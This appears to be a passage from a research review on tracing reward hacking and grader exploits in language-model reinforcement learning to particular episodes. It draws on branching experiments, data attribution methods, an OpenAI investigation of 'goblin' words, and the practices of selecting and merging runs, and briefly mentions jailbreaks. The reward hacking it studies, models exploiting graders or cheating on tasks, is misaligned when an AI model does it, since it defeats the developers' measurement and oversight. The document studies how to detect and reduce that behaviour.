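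For a single episode to decide whether a trait appears, substitutes must be rare, but the episode must also change the model a good deal, and one reward seldom establishes a trait. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, exploits became frequent only after hundreds of rewards. As a check, they built a judge that accepted any answer that lacked the usual box around the final result, and the model began to exploit it at step 150, after about 300 accepted samples. In their run without planted exploits, substitutes were rare, but the few exploits that appeared didn't establish the trait.

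Even in a close race between two exploits, one reward may make little difference. When two of Lyu and colleagues' patterns were closely matched, one extra reward at the start would raise the weaker pattern's chance of winning only from about 23% to about 24%, ignoring any feedback.

Deleting a whole class of episodes also removes the substitutes for any one of them. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour with a known cause. Qwen2.5-1.5B first learned from ten supervised examples to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", and GRPO training then added a large reward bonus to some of the rollouts that contained this answer. Retraining without the boosted rollouts lowered the rate of the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points across three seeds. Removing the same number of other rollouts at random did not change the rate with any seed. The boosted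 rollouts therefore mattered as a set, although each one might have been dispensable on its own.

The measurements are coarse, since the test had only 20 prompts and a 15-point difference is three prompts. Chance differences between runs were also large. In a closely matched setup, three runs with identical settings produced the behaviour on 100%, 40% and 70% of the prompts. Someone who compared a single run with the boosted rollouts to a single run without them, under different seeds, could easily have mistaken chance variation for the effect of the deletion, or missed the effect.

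### Backup causes and sensitive causes

Philosophers call the replacement problem *preemption*. In the standard example, Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle while Billy stands ready to throw if she doesn't. The bottle would have broken anyway, but nearly everyone agrees that Suzy broke it. Hitchcock (2007) notes that many philosophers take such cases to show that one event can cause another even if the second doesn't depend on the first. Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* contrasts dependence with the thesis that causes connect to their effects through an unbroken chain of intermediate events. Such a chain may well connect the episode at step 10 to the trait. The episode's reward led to an update, the update made the exploit more likely, and later rollouts contained it more often.

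The comparison isn't perfect, because Billy never throws, but in a run with two rewarded exploits per step, the episodes that could have substituted for a given one do occur, and each adds its own update. The trait then results from hundreds of small contributions together, none of which was necessary.

Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, mentions a way to handle cases with several sufficient causes, which is to remove all but one and check whether the effect depends on the one that remains. In training, this would mean rewarding one exploit and rejecting all the others. If a trait needs hundreds of rewards to form, this test would at most detect a slight rise in the exploit's probability. That rise is the episode's own contribution, and it could be real even if the episode made no difference to whether the final model cheats.

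The answer also depends on how precisely we describe the effect. Woodward points out that small changes in the throw affect exactly how a bottle shatters, but not whether it shatters. Similarly, deleting almost any episode that produced an update would change the exact final weights, so almost every such episode is a cause of that exact model. It doesn't follow that each one is a cause of the model's tendency to cheat.

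Woodward's main subject is a different property of causal claims. A claim is *sensitive* if it holds in the actual circumstances but would fail under modest changes to them. He separates two statements that usually accompany a causal claim:

- If the cause occurred, the effect would occur.
- If the cause did not occur, the effect would not occur.

He argues that people care mostly about how robust the former is. His example comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who imagines writing a strong letter of recommendation. The letter gets someone a job, and the displaced candidates move to other cities, meet different partners and have children who would not otherwise have existed. Those children eventually die, and their deaths depend on the letter because without it they would never have lived. But a slight change along the way, such as a shorter stay in a bar, would have broken this chain of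 events. A shot through the heart at close range, in contrast, would kill in almost any ordinary circumstances.

Woodward admits that it is partly a matter of judgement which changes in circumstances count. He also describes a more definite version, in which one specifies a set of possible circumstances, with a measure over them, and asks in how many the relation holds. Repeated training runs offer just that. The possible circumstances are the random choices after the episode, and the training program determines their probabilities. The share of continuations that develop the trait after the episode then measures how robust the first statement is, and the share that develop it without the episode tests the second. Three invented cases show how the two can combine:

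| Trait appears after the episode | Trait appears without it | What the episode did |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | It reliably led to the trait, and little else did |
| 10% | 0.1% | It was nearly indispensable, but usually not enough |
| 98% | 97% | The trait was coming anyway |

The middle row resembles Lewis's letter. The episode makes the trait a hundred times as likely, yet nine out of ten continuations don't develop it. The ratio alone would exaggerate the episode's effect, while the difference of about 10 percentage points doesn't show how rarely the trait arises without the episode.

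A claim that an episode caused a trait has to include the range of circumstances in which it holds. An episode might lead to cheating under nearly every seed, but only at the learning rate the trainer happened to use. Woodward notes that long causal chains can be robust and short ones fragile, so the time between an episode and a trait doesn't show how sensitive the link is to circumstances. An event at step 3 can be a robust cause if the feedback loop reliably amplifies it.

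### Restarting from before and after the event

Researchers can measure the change in probability by branching. They save a checkpoint just before the event and another just after it, start many runs from each with new seeds, train them all to the same final step, and count how often the trait appears. If 8 of 40 runs from the earlier checkpoint cheat and 20 of 40 from the later one do, the event raised the probability of cheating by about 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly 10 to 50.

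The two checkpoints differ by that whole training step, which may include hundreds of rollouts. To isolate one episode, the researcher would repeat the update from the same checkpoint with and without that episode, then branch from both results. Each branch should restore the optimiser's internal state, since resetting it would change how the model learns.

Biologists have run this kind of test on bacteria. In 1988 Richard Lenski's laboratory founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single clone. Every day the laboratory moves 1% of each population to fresh liquid, and every 500 generations it freezes a sample that can later grow again (Blount, 2011, *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*). The liquid contains a little glucose for food and about twelve times as much citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations,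 one population evolved the ability to use the citrate and soon grew several times larger. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reports that none of the other eleven had evolved this ability after more than 65,000 generations.

The ability might have required one extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or it might have become possible only after earlier mutations. If earlier mutations were needed, restarts from late samples should succeed more often than restarts from early ones. Otherwise, both should succeed equally rarely.

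Blount, Borland and Lenski published the test in 2008. They restarted evolution from 270 clones frozen at many points in the population's history. Seventeen new citrate-using mutants arose from 13 of the clones, all of which dated from generation 20,000 or later. None arose among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 clones of the first 15,000 generations. The population's potential to evolve citrate use had therefore changed more than 11,000 generations before the trait appeared.

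A later study, *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012), explained part of the history and divided it into three stages. *Potentiation* made the trait reachable. *Actualization* produced the trait when a copied stretch of DNA put a silent gene for importing citrate under the control of a switch that works in oxygen. *Refinement* turned a barely useful ability into a strong one through extra copies of the new arrangement.

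The team also compared branches of the population's family tree. In the branch where citrate use first evolved, 8 of 37 tested clones produced citrate users again, compared with 4 of 152 in two other branches. The team concluded that potentiation took at least two mutations, one shared by all three branches and one found only in the successful branch. Because potentiation raised the chance of citrate use but most clones failed even in the successful branch, potentiation was a sensitive cause of the trait.

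The same could happen in a training run. The first rewarded exploit in a log is the equivalent of the DNA copying event, but the change that made it reachable may have come much earlier, in episodes that contain no cheating, such as honest rollouts that taught the model to open the grader's files. A checkpoint's current behaviour may not reveal that change. In another of Lenski's populations, replays helped to explain why one lineage eventually beat a fitter rival. The winner was more likely to produce highly beneficial mutations later.

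The bacteria also show why the range of circumstances matters. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, object to treating citrate use as an almost unrepeatable accident, because it evolved within 12 to 100 generations when experimenters selected for it directly. This doesn't refute the replays, which concern the conditions of the original experiment, but it does mean that the trait was rare under those conditions rather than for *E. coli* in general.

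Such replays remain uncommon even in biology, where five of the 51 evolution experiments in the 2018 review restarted populations from earlier points in their own history. For language models, no published study seems to have compared restarts from before and after an event to find what gave a reinforcement learning run a particular trait. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) branches runs from saved checkpoints, restoring the optimiser's state and giving each branch the remaining text in a new order, but it covers pretraining and doesn't examine dispositions. Bansal and colleagues come somewhat closer by starting reinforcement learning runs from successive pretraining checkpoints, but those checkpoints are billions of tokens apart, so the results can't be attributed to any particular event. Geodesic's list of questions for others to study includes how outcomes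 are distributed across runs and how that distribution depends on the first few steps.

The compute required is one likely reason for the gap. Detecting a rise from 20% to 50% with 80% reliability takes about 39 continuations from each checkpoint. Deng and colleagues used about 9,000 GPU hours for 325 small runs, or 28 hours each, so this test would take up to 2,200 GPU hours at their scale. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% would take about 1,570 continuations from each checkpoint and up to 88,000 GPU hours. Branching is therefore practical for large effects in small models, but infeasible for an episode that changes the outcome by one point, like the extra reward in the close race above.

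### Whether episode-level claims are worth making

On one view, the claim that an episode caused a trait is true as a matter of history and needs no further defence. In this run, the grader rewarded this rollout, which pushed the weights towards cheating. That remains true even if other rollouts might have had the same effect, just as Suzy broke the bottle even if Billy was ready to break it had she missed.

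The best objection to tracing a trait to one episode is that the same can often be said of many others. If a trait took 400 rewarded exploits to develop, each of them is part of its history, and singling out the first suggests an importance it may not have. A trainer who deletes that episode will get another model that cheats. The objection no longer holds when the episode had a large effect and few others could have replaced it, because the trait would probably not have developed without it.

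Others would keep only claims about distributions of runs, such as "40% of runs with this setup learn to cheat". Trainers choose setups, not individual samples, and another laboratory can check a percentage by repeating the runs. Such claims can also be about specific prompts. Deng and colleagues used simulated runs to predict which prompts contributed unusually strongly to reward hacking, and further training runs confirmed that acting on these predictions delayed the hacking. A prompt is a more useful target than a rollout because it remains in the setup for later runs.

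A developer releases only one model. If one run in ten produces a model that misbehaves, and the developer releases that model, the 10% rate doesn't explain what went wrong in its training. Similarly, knowing that one population in twelve evolved citrate use wouldn't have revealed that its potential to do so had changed by generation 20,000. Branching shows that claims about a single run and claims about a distribution are compatible, since it describes an event in one run's history by its effect on the distribution of continuations.

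A third position is that propensity and reward really explain the trait, and episodes are only the means by which they take effect. The evidence for this is good where runs agree. For example, exposure predicted the first exploit in Lyu and colleagues' main runs, and Li and colleagues' repeated runs nearly always settled on the same token. Describing which sample came first in each of those runs would add little.

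But a factor that two runs share can't explain why they ended differently. Nautiyal's three runs had the same settings, and their results ranged from 40% to 100%. Propensity also changes during training, partly because of the episodes themselves, so citing the propensity at step 100 doesn't explain how it became so high.

We can define the size of each part exactly. Let p_t be the probability that the final model has the trait, given everything that has happened up to step t. Branching the run from just before and just after a step gives an estimate of the change, p_(t+1) − p_t. In a run that ends with the trait, the probability finishes at 1, so the changes add up to 1 − p_0, where p_0 is the share of all runs of the setup that develop the trait. If p_0 is 95%, the events of the run account for a net 5 percentage points, and propensity and reward had already made the trait very likely before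 the run began. If p_0 is 2%, the events account for a net 98 points. That increase may come mostly from one lucky step or be spread over thousands, and some steps may have lowered the probability.

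## What data attribution methods estimate when runs differ

Branching takes dozens of runs to test a single event, and a training run contains thousands of episodes. Data attribution takes less compute. It estimates, usually without retraining, how a model's behaviour would change if the trainer removed or reweighted a training example. Developers use it to find mislabelled or poisoned data and to trace a model's mistakes to particular examples.

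Researchers developed most of these methods for training on a fixed dataset. Let w be the list of weights, with w_i = 1 if example i counts normally and 0 if the trainer leaves it out. Let f(w) be some measurement of the resulting model, such as its loss on a test question. The *leave-one-out* effect of example i is then

f(all examples) − f(all examples except i)

This difference has a definite value only if training is deterministic. If the same data can produce different models, f(w) is a random quantity. One solution is to fix all the random choices, and another is to compare distributions of runs. These approaches can produce very different estimates for the same example.

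### One model or the distribution of models

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, start from the error of a prediction f̂, averaged over training randomness:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f)

A better attribution method can reduce only the first term. The second is the variance between runs, which no method can predict from the data alone. *Single-run attribution* (Ilyas and Engstrom call it single-model attribution) removes this term by fixing the initial weights, the order of the data and every other random choice. f is then an ordinary function of the weights w, with the approximation

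f̂(w) = f(1) + Σ_i (∂f/∂w_i)(w_i − 1)

Here f(1) is the measurement with every weight equal to 1, and the derivatives are taken at that point. Removing example i changes its weight by −1, so the predicted change in the measurement is minus the derivative with respect to that weight. MAGIC calculates these derivatives exactly by working backwards through the whole training run. In practice this takes three to five times as much compute as the training, and each additional test question takes the same amount again.

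The predictions are very accurate for small changes. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training data, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for a small image classifier and 0.97 for the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions. The best earlier methods reached about 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than chance on Gemma. Accuracy fell as the share of data removed rose towards 20%, because the formula is a linear approximation. The method also works only if training responds smoothly to small changes in the weights, so many standard training recipes have to be adjusted first.

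A single-run attribution estimate applies to one model, trained with one set of random choices. A training example with a large effect on that model may have none under another seed. Averaging single-run estimates over many seeds gives the example's average effect, but that average can't be used to recover its effect on a particular model.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, instead treat each run as one draw from a distribution of possible models. If X is the measurement after training with the example and Y is the measurement after training without it, then

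distributional influence = Δ(distribution of X, distribution of Y)

where Δ is some measure of how the two distributions differ. It could be the difference in means, E[X] − E[Y], or the change in variance, Var(Y) − Var(X). It could also be the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the results would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

The choice of Δ matters when an example affects the spread of runs more than their average. Suppose the measurement is the share of tasks on which a model cheats, and the runs turn out as follows:

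| | Half of the runs | Other half | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the example | 10% | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Without it | 35% | 45% | 40% | 5 points |

The difference in means is zero, so the example has no influence by that measure. But removing it reduces the variance from 900 to 25, and the Wasserstein distance is 25 points.

Suppose also that, under the same seed, a run that reaches a 10% cheating rate with the example would have reached 35% without it, and a run that reaches 70% would have reached 45%. Single-run attribution would correctly show that the example lowered cheating by 25 points in half of the models and raised it by 25 points in the others. A developer investigating one model that cheats 70% of the time needs to know about that 25-point increase, while one who wants repeated runs to agree needs the change in variance.

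In an artificial curve-fitting task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. They also used attribution to select images of handwritten digits whose removal should reduce the variance between runs with little change in the mean, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

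When two training examples have the same average effect, it may be unclear which matters more. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) compare an example whose removal always raises accuracy by 0.1 points with one whose removal raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten. Someone who plans to retrain once would do better to remove the first. Someone who plans to train twenty models and keep the best would prefer to remove the second, because there is an 88% chance that at least one of them would gain the full point.

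Panda and colleagues define a data point's influence by how easily a statistical test could distinguish runs that include it from runs that don't. If both sets of results follow bell curves of equal width, the score μ is the distance between the curves' centers in standard deviations. At μ = 1, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the removal from a single run only about 26% of the time. To avoid hundreds of retrainings, their algorithm estimates μ indirectly, without training a model that excludes the data point. During training on the full dataset, it compares the gradients of batches that include the point with those of batches that don't.

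### Effects smaller than the noise between runs

In most deep learning, removing one example changes the model less than changing the seed does. Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, showed this with small image classifiers trained on about 1,000 handwritten characters. They measured each image's leave-one-out effect by retraining without it, under four seeds. When only the initial weights differed, these effects had a correlation between seeds of just 0.04 for digits and 0.01 for letters. When only the order of the data differed, the correlations were 0.11 and below 0.01. For digits, the most influential tenth of the training images under one set of initial weights shared 19% of its members with the most influential tenth under another, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

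Some approximations that need little compute were far more consistent. Estimates from one that compares only the directions of two examples' gradients had a correlation of about 0.96 across initial weights. But the results of retraining hardly agree with one another, so this consistency can't mean that the method predicts them. The most consistent methods were also the worst at finding deliberately poisoned examples.

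Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested whether the effect of removing each training image could be distinguished from variation between runs. They trained classifiers on 150 images of digits or 500 small photographs, ten times on the full set and ten times without each image. When the initial weights varied, the p-values averaged 0.33 for digits and 0.69 for photographs. In a well-calibrated test, p-values average 0.5 when there is no effect, so the typical effect on photographs was indistinguishable from noise.

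When every run started from the same weights and only the batches varied, the averages fell to 0.025 for digits and 0.49 for photographs. Reinforcement learning runs on a language model also share their starting weights, which should help but may not be enough, since the average for a larger model with adapters was 0.79 even on the digits. In most of their experiments, Nguyen and colleagues found a few pairs of training and test images with a consistent effect, and they recommend trusting attribution only in such cases.

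More runs can reveal a small effect, but *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey of the field, points out that halving the margin of error takes four times as many runs. If runs have a standard deviation of 2 points and an example shifts the average by 0.1, detecting the shift with 80% reliability takes about 6,300 runs with the example and 6,300 without it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that failing to predict a single retraining doesn't prove a method wrong, because the method may correctly predict a shift in the distribution that is too small to see in one run.

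Variance between runs can also hide the effect of changing a whole dataset. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports that, of three identically configured runs in the Greek reasoning experiment, two scored close to 76% and the third scored 68.7%. That comparison invalidated five conclusions about data and recipes that the team had already written down.

Newer tests on language models are somewhat more encouraging when the aim is to find a group of examples with a strong common effect. Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a small instruction set containing 50 added examples biased against Joe Biden. Averaged over three seeds, the fifth of the data that their method ranked highest contained more than 60% of the biased examples. A standard method that averages gradient similarities over the run found 44%, and random selection would find 20%. Across the whole dataset, their method's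 scores also varied 64% less between seeds, relative to the size of the scores. In a separate experiment with images of digits, they swapped the positions of two images in the training order and changed nothing else. Conventional methods gave an image a high score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later.

Adding up attribution scores within groups makes them a little more stable. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) traces models for tabular data back to their synthetic training tasks. With influence functions, a standard family of approximations to the leave-one-out effect, the stability of rankings across seeds and checkpoints rose from 0.85 for single tasks to 0.91 for groups of tasks from the same generating mechanism. For three other methods, it rose by 0.02 to 0.06. However, two methods can each give reproducible rankings that differ on which tasks matter.

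Many attribution experiments still use one seed. *Under the Influence* (2026), which traces small language models' grammar and factual knowledge to their training text, lists this as a limitation and attributes it to the cost of computing.

### When later data depend on the example

All of these experiments used fixed datasets. In reinforcement learning, researchers also have to specify whether the later data stay fixed after a deletion or the model generates them again. These are two of the counterfactuals distinguished in the previous section.

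Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid the problem by looking at one round of training at a time. They use proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm from which GRPO was derived. In each round, the current policy fills a buffer with new records, and the program then updates the model on that buffer several times. Within the round, the buffer is a fixed dataset. The *local* influence of record i is

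I_i = Σ_j ⟨ ∇f(θ_j), ∇L(θ_j, z_i) ⟩

The sum covers the updates j in that round that used record z_i. L is the objective that PPO maximises, and f is the behaviour of interest, such as the log-probability of a certain action. The product in the brackets is positive if training on the record moves the weights in a direction that increases f.

These scores helped diagnose and improve training. In simple games, the most harmful records tended to have badly wrong advantage estimates, such as a poor move the algorithm had rated as better than average. Leaving out harmful records made it possible to match standard training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds across six environments, with three seeds each. When Hu and colleagues trained GPT-Neo 2.7B to produce less toxic text, the same filter cut the running time to about a quarter. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) also uses approximate attribution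 to filter rollouts when training language models with PPO.

The records that strengthen a behaviour also change during a run. In a driving simulation, Hu and colleagues studied how an agent learned to slow down behind another car. Early on, the most influential records came from almost any situation where slowing down had worked well or another action had not. Later, the influential ones came mainly from situations similar to the target one. Near the end of learning, most influence scores were close to zero and dominated by noise.

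Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their local scores lack a clear counterfactual interpretation. Adding them up over a whole run doesn't supply one. The changes in f from one step to the next do add up to the total change:

[f(θ_1) − f(θ_0)] + [f(θ_2) − f(θ_1)] + … + [f(θ_T) − f(θ_(T−1))] = f(θ_T) − f(θ_0)

We can therefore divide the total among the steps, and approximately among the episodes within each step. But each term describes an update from the weights the model had actually reached by then. Karthikeyan and Søgaard point out that in ordinary training, removing an example changes every later state of the model, and therefore the effect of every later example. So an episode's share of the total is not the amount by which the total would fall if the episode were removed.

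The gap can be large even if the later data stay the same. Suppose an episode moves the weights by one unit in some direction. After 300 more updates, that displacement will be about 0.05 units if each update shrinks it by 1%, or about 20 units if each enlarges it by 1%, but the local score is the same in both cases.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, try to estimate the effect of a full rerun, including the new rollouts. They track the displacement Δ that results from removing one sample. In simplified notation, each update in a later round changes it as follows:

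Δ_new = A Δ + B Δ_start

The matrix A describes how the update shrinks or enlarges the displacement when the data stay the same, which Liu and colleagues call the *optimization effect*. Δ_start is the displacement at the start of the round, when the policy generated its rollouts. B describes how the change in those rollouts affects the update, which they call the *sampling effect*. In LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game, some samples looked harmful within their own round but proved beneficial after several more rounds.

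The sampling effect is hard to fit into single-run attribution. If all random numbers are fixed, a tiny change in the weights almost never changes which token the program picks, so a derivative like MAGIC's would miss the effect, even though deleting an episode could change many tokens. Liu and colleagues instead use the change in each rollout's probability, so their sampling term describes an average over the rollouts the model might have generated, not what would have happened in this particular run.

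In their tests, the sampling effect hardly mattered. They removed sets of training samples for two simulated robots, retrained with new rollouts, and compared the results with the predictions. The rank correlations were 0.192 and 0.218 with the sampling term and 0.191 and 0.218 without it. For a local method, they were 0.055 and 0.138. But the tests covered only two consecutive rounds, so a feedback loop had little time to act, and correlations of about 0.2 leave most of the variation unexplained. Their theoretical bound on the sampling effect assumes that the learning rate falls steadily from round to round, so it doesn't cover runs with a constant rate.

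Liu and colleagues do not establish when the sampling effect becomes dominant. It plausibly does when a rare exploit becomes common after its first few rewards, as in run B of the previous section.

The optimization effect is also harder to estimate over a long run. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) identifies the learning rate and the length of training as the main factors behind the error in such step-by-step approximations, but its experiments covered only supervised learning.

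For GRPO on a language model, the most direct test is Nautiyal's experiment with the planted nonsense word. Ranking training steps by gradient size alone located the responsible steps 4.2 to 4.5 times as well as chance. On two of three seeds, this matched or beat the best method that used information about the behaviour. After Nautiyal controlled for how fluent the text was, the results for individual rollouts varied between seeds and even between sets of generated responses. So although the boosted rollouts mattered as a set, these scores could not reliably identify them individually.

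### OpenAI's search for the source of the goblins

A developer may have more success tracing a model's habit to a reward than to an episode. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such an investigation. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI then found that the words were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

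The prompt for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference. To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

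Comparing outputs for the same task is a sensible test, because algorithms such as GRPO make the same comparison. But the test doesn't show that the reward favoured the words themselves, because answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and the words could have spread along with the playfulness. The 76.2% figure measures how consistent the preference was across datasets, not how strong it was.

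The trainers applied this reward only with the Nerdy prompt, yet creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI attributes this to transfer from the Nerdy training and describes a feedback loop that could strengthen the habit. As the words become more common in rollouts, some of those rollouts are used for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model even more likely to use the words. This loop can carry a habit from one model to the next, whereas the loops in earlier sections operate within a single run. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

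OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with it. OpenAI added an instruction against the habit to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool.

OpenAI attributes its models' habit of using goblin metaphors to a reward and a loop, and identifies no single episode as the cause. That is enough to decide what to change in training, but it only partly explains why the habit first grew. OpenAI doesn't explain why its models produced goblin metaphors for the reward to reinforce. The habit may also have started before GPT-5.1, when OpenAI first clearly noticed it. OpenAI reports no repeated runs with the same reward, so we can't tell whether goblins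 were the likely outcome from the start or whether another run might have favored a different creature, such as pigeons.

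## Choosing, averaging and steering runs

Tracing a habit to its source, as OpenAI did with the goblins, helps with the next model. To get a better model the first time, a developer can train several and choose among them, merge their weights, or try to make each run depend less on luck.

### Keeping the best run

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), lists scores for repeated runs of its supervised fine-tuning stage. Five runs of the 8-billion-parameter model had average benchmark scores between 59.8 and 60.1, so choosing the best run gained about 0.2 points over the mean. Three runs of the 70-billion-parameter model scored 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6, so choosing the best gained 1.1 points. Each run took about 190 GPU hours for the smaller model and 3,200 for the larger.

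If scores are normally distributed, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above it. Average benchmark scores often have a standard deviation of about half a point across repeated reinforcement learning runs. Training five runs and keeping the best would then gain about 0.6 points for five times the compute, and some of that gain would be luck in the evaluation.

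Choosing by score also affects which hidden traits the released model is likely to have. Suppose 20% of runs learn an exploit, and a run that has learned it always scores highest. The best of five will then be an exploiting model whenever at least one is present, which happens 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). A developer who trained only once would have got one 20% of the time. The danger is smaller if the exploit raises the score less:

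| Runs trained | Exploit doesn't affect the score | Exploit adds one standard deviation | Exploiting runs always score highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 20% | 34% | 49% |
| 5 | 20% | 41% | 67% |
| 10 | 20% | 50% | 89% |

Each percentage is the chance that the chosen model has the exploit. The third column assumes normally distributed scores with the same spread in both kinds of run.

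Training more runs and choosing among them by score makes no difference to a trait unrelated to the score. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* repeats Ai2's recipe of supervised fine-tuning and DPO with different seeds, giving every model the same preference pairs. The resulting models break on different jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. Developers who chose among such models by benchmark score could easily overlook this difference and not know which jailbreaks their chosen model was vulnerable to.

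Choosing a run by a narrow score can also favour a model that is worse on other tests. Some of the 8B reinforcement learning runs in *Tulu 3* reached 89.4% on school mathematics and others reached 84.8% on instruction following, compared with 87.6% and 82.4% for the released model. But these higher-scoring models tended to do worse on other tests. The team also tried different KL penalties at this stage, so chance may not be the only reason the runs differed.

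A separate test for the exploit helps, but choosing by score afterwards weakens the protection. Suppose the test catches 90% of exploiting runs and the developer discards those. Each run then has a 2% chance of having the exploit and passing the test. If such a run always scores highest, the best of five will have the exploit about 10% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵), compared with 67% without the test. A model picked at random from the runs that passed would have it only about 2.4% of the time (0.02/0.82). Picking at random may be the better rule when the score gains are small and the exploit is serious.

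Choosing a model before reinforcement learning saves compute, but only if early scores predict later ones. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) examines this for models trained with fine-tuning and then GRPO. In an experiment with Llama3-8B-Instruct, the score after fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in the final score. The best model before reinforcement learning was typically not the best one after it. The fine-tuned models differed in more than their seeds, including how long they had trained, so this percentage could be higher or lower for models that differ only by chance.

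### Merging several runs

Instead of discarding all but one run, a developer can average their weights. Suppose M runs start from the same model, and write the total weight change in run m as s + u_m, where s is the part that all runs share and u_m is peculiar to that run. The average change is then

s + (u_1 + u_2 + … + u_M) / M

Averaging the weights of M runs preserves the weight changes they all share and shrinks any change unique to one run to 1/M of its size. With five runs, an exploit that only one of them learned would keep a fifth of its weight change. If all five learned the exploit through the same weight change, the average would keep the whole change. Averaging can therefore dilute the quirks of single runs, but not the changes that the reward reliably produces. Behaviour isn't proportional to weights, so keeping a fifth of the change might remove the exploit or leave much of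 it in place.

In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) merged independent reinforcement learning runs. They trained Google's Gemma 7B to satisfy a reward model of human preferences, in runs that differed only in the order of the prompts. The weight changes from different runs were nearly at right angles to one another, so the part they shared was small compared with the parts unique to each run.

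When two changes of equal length are at right angles, their plain average is only 0.71 times as long as either, so the merged model is closer to the starting model. Ramé and colleagues therefore used spherical interpolation, which restores the length. For an equal merge of two such changes, this means multiplying the plain average by about 1.41, so whatever is specific to one run keeps 71% of its strength instead of 50%. Spherical merging raised the reward above that of the original runs. Plain averaging had less effect on reward but kept the model closer to where it started, so a developer who mainly wants to weaken the chance effects of individual runs might prefer it.

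The full method merges two runs, moves the result part of the way back to the starting model, and trains two more runs from there. Ramé and colleagues compared their models' answers with those of Mixtral 8x7B, another open model, on a preference scale from −1.5 to 1.5. A single run scored 0.07, the first merged model 0.13 and the third 0.18. By the third round they had trained six runs for a total of 46,000 steps, about five times the length of one 9,000-step run. Two more rounds brought no further gain.

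These results concern reward, preferences and benchmarks, so they don't show how merging affects dispositions. Merging works because models fine-tuned from the same starting model usually perform well all along the straight line between their weights, an empirical regularity called *linear mode connectivity*. This may not hold between runs with different dispositions. For instance, the two kinds of BERT model that McCoy and colleagues found sit in separate basins of the loss landscape, and a model halfway between two basins can be worse than either. A merged model therefore needs the same safety tests as a newly trained one.

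Ai2's reports show mixed results from merging at other stages of training. For the 32B base model in *Olmo 3* (2025), the team ran midtraining twice with different seeds. The merged model scored 2.9 and 1.6 points higher on mathematics than the two originals. Early experiments with the 7B model showed no similar gain, so the team midtrained it only once. In *Tulu 3*, the best merge of two 70B fine-tuning runs scored 72.5, above the pair's mean of 71.3 but no better than the stronger of the two, and the team kept the best single run. Merging takes as much training as choosing the best run, since both need several runs, and the merged model takes no more compute to use than a single one.

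### Steering a run

Larger groups or a lower learning rate should make the outcome less random, as in Geodesic's simulations. Halving the spread this way takes about four times as many rollouts. Because generating rollouts uses most of the compute, a run could need almost four times as much compute in total. In *Olmo 3*, reinforcement learning for the 32B reasoning model used 20 machines to generate rollouts and 8 to update the model. A narrower spread only makes runs more certain to reach the outcome that the starting model and the reward already make most likely. If that outcome is an exploit, larger groups will make more runs learn it.

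Experiments offer more support for changing what the starting model tends to do. Lyu and colleagues compared three runs whose starting models contained planted exploits with three matched runs whose starting models did not. All three runs with planted exploits ended in exploitation, and none of the others did. If planting made no difference and three of the six runs ended in exploitation, there would be a 5% chance that they were the three with planted exploits. Khalifa and colleagues kept cheating near zero in one run by removing every cheating example from the fine-tuning data. In Geodesic's toy model, however, a low starting probability only delays the exploit, so it helps only if the run ends before the exploit takes hold. Fixing the grader is also limited, because the model can move on to another loophole when one is closed.

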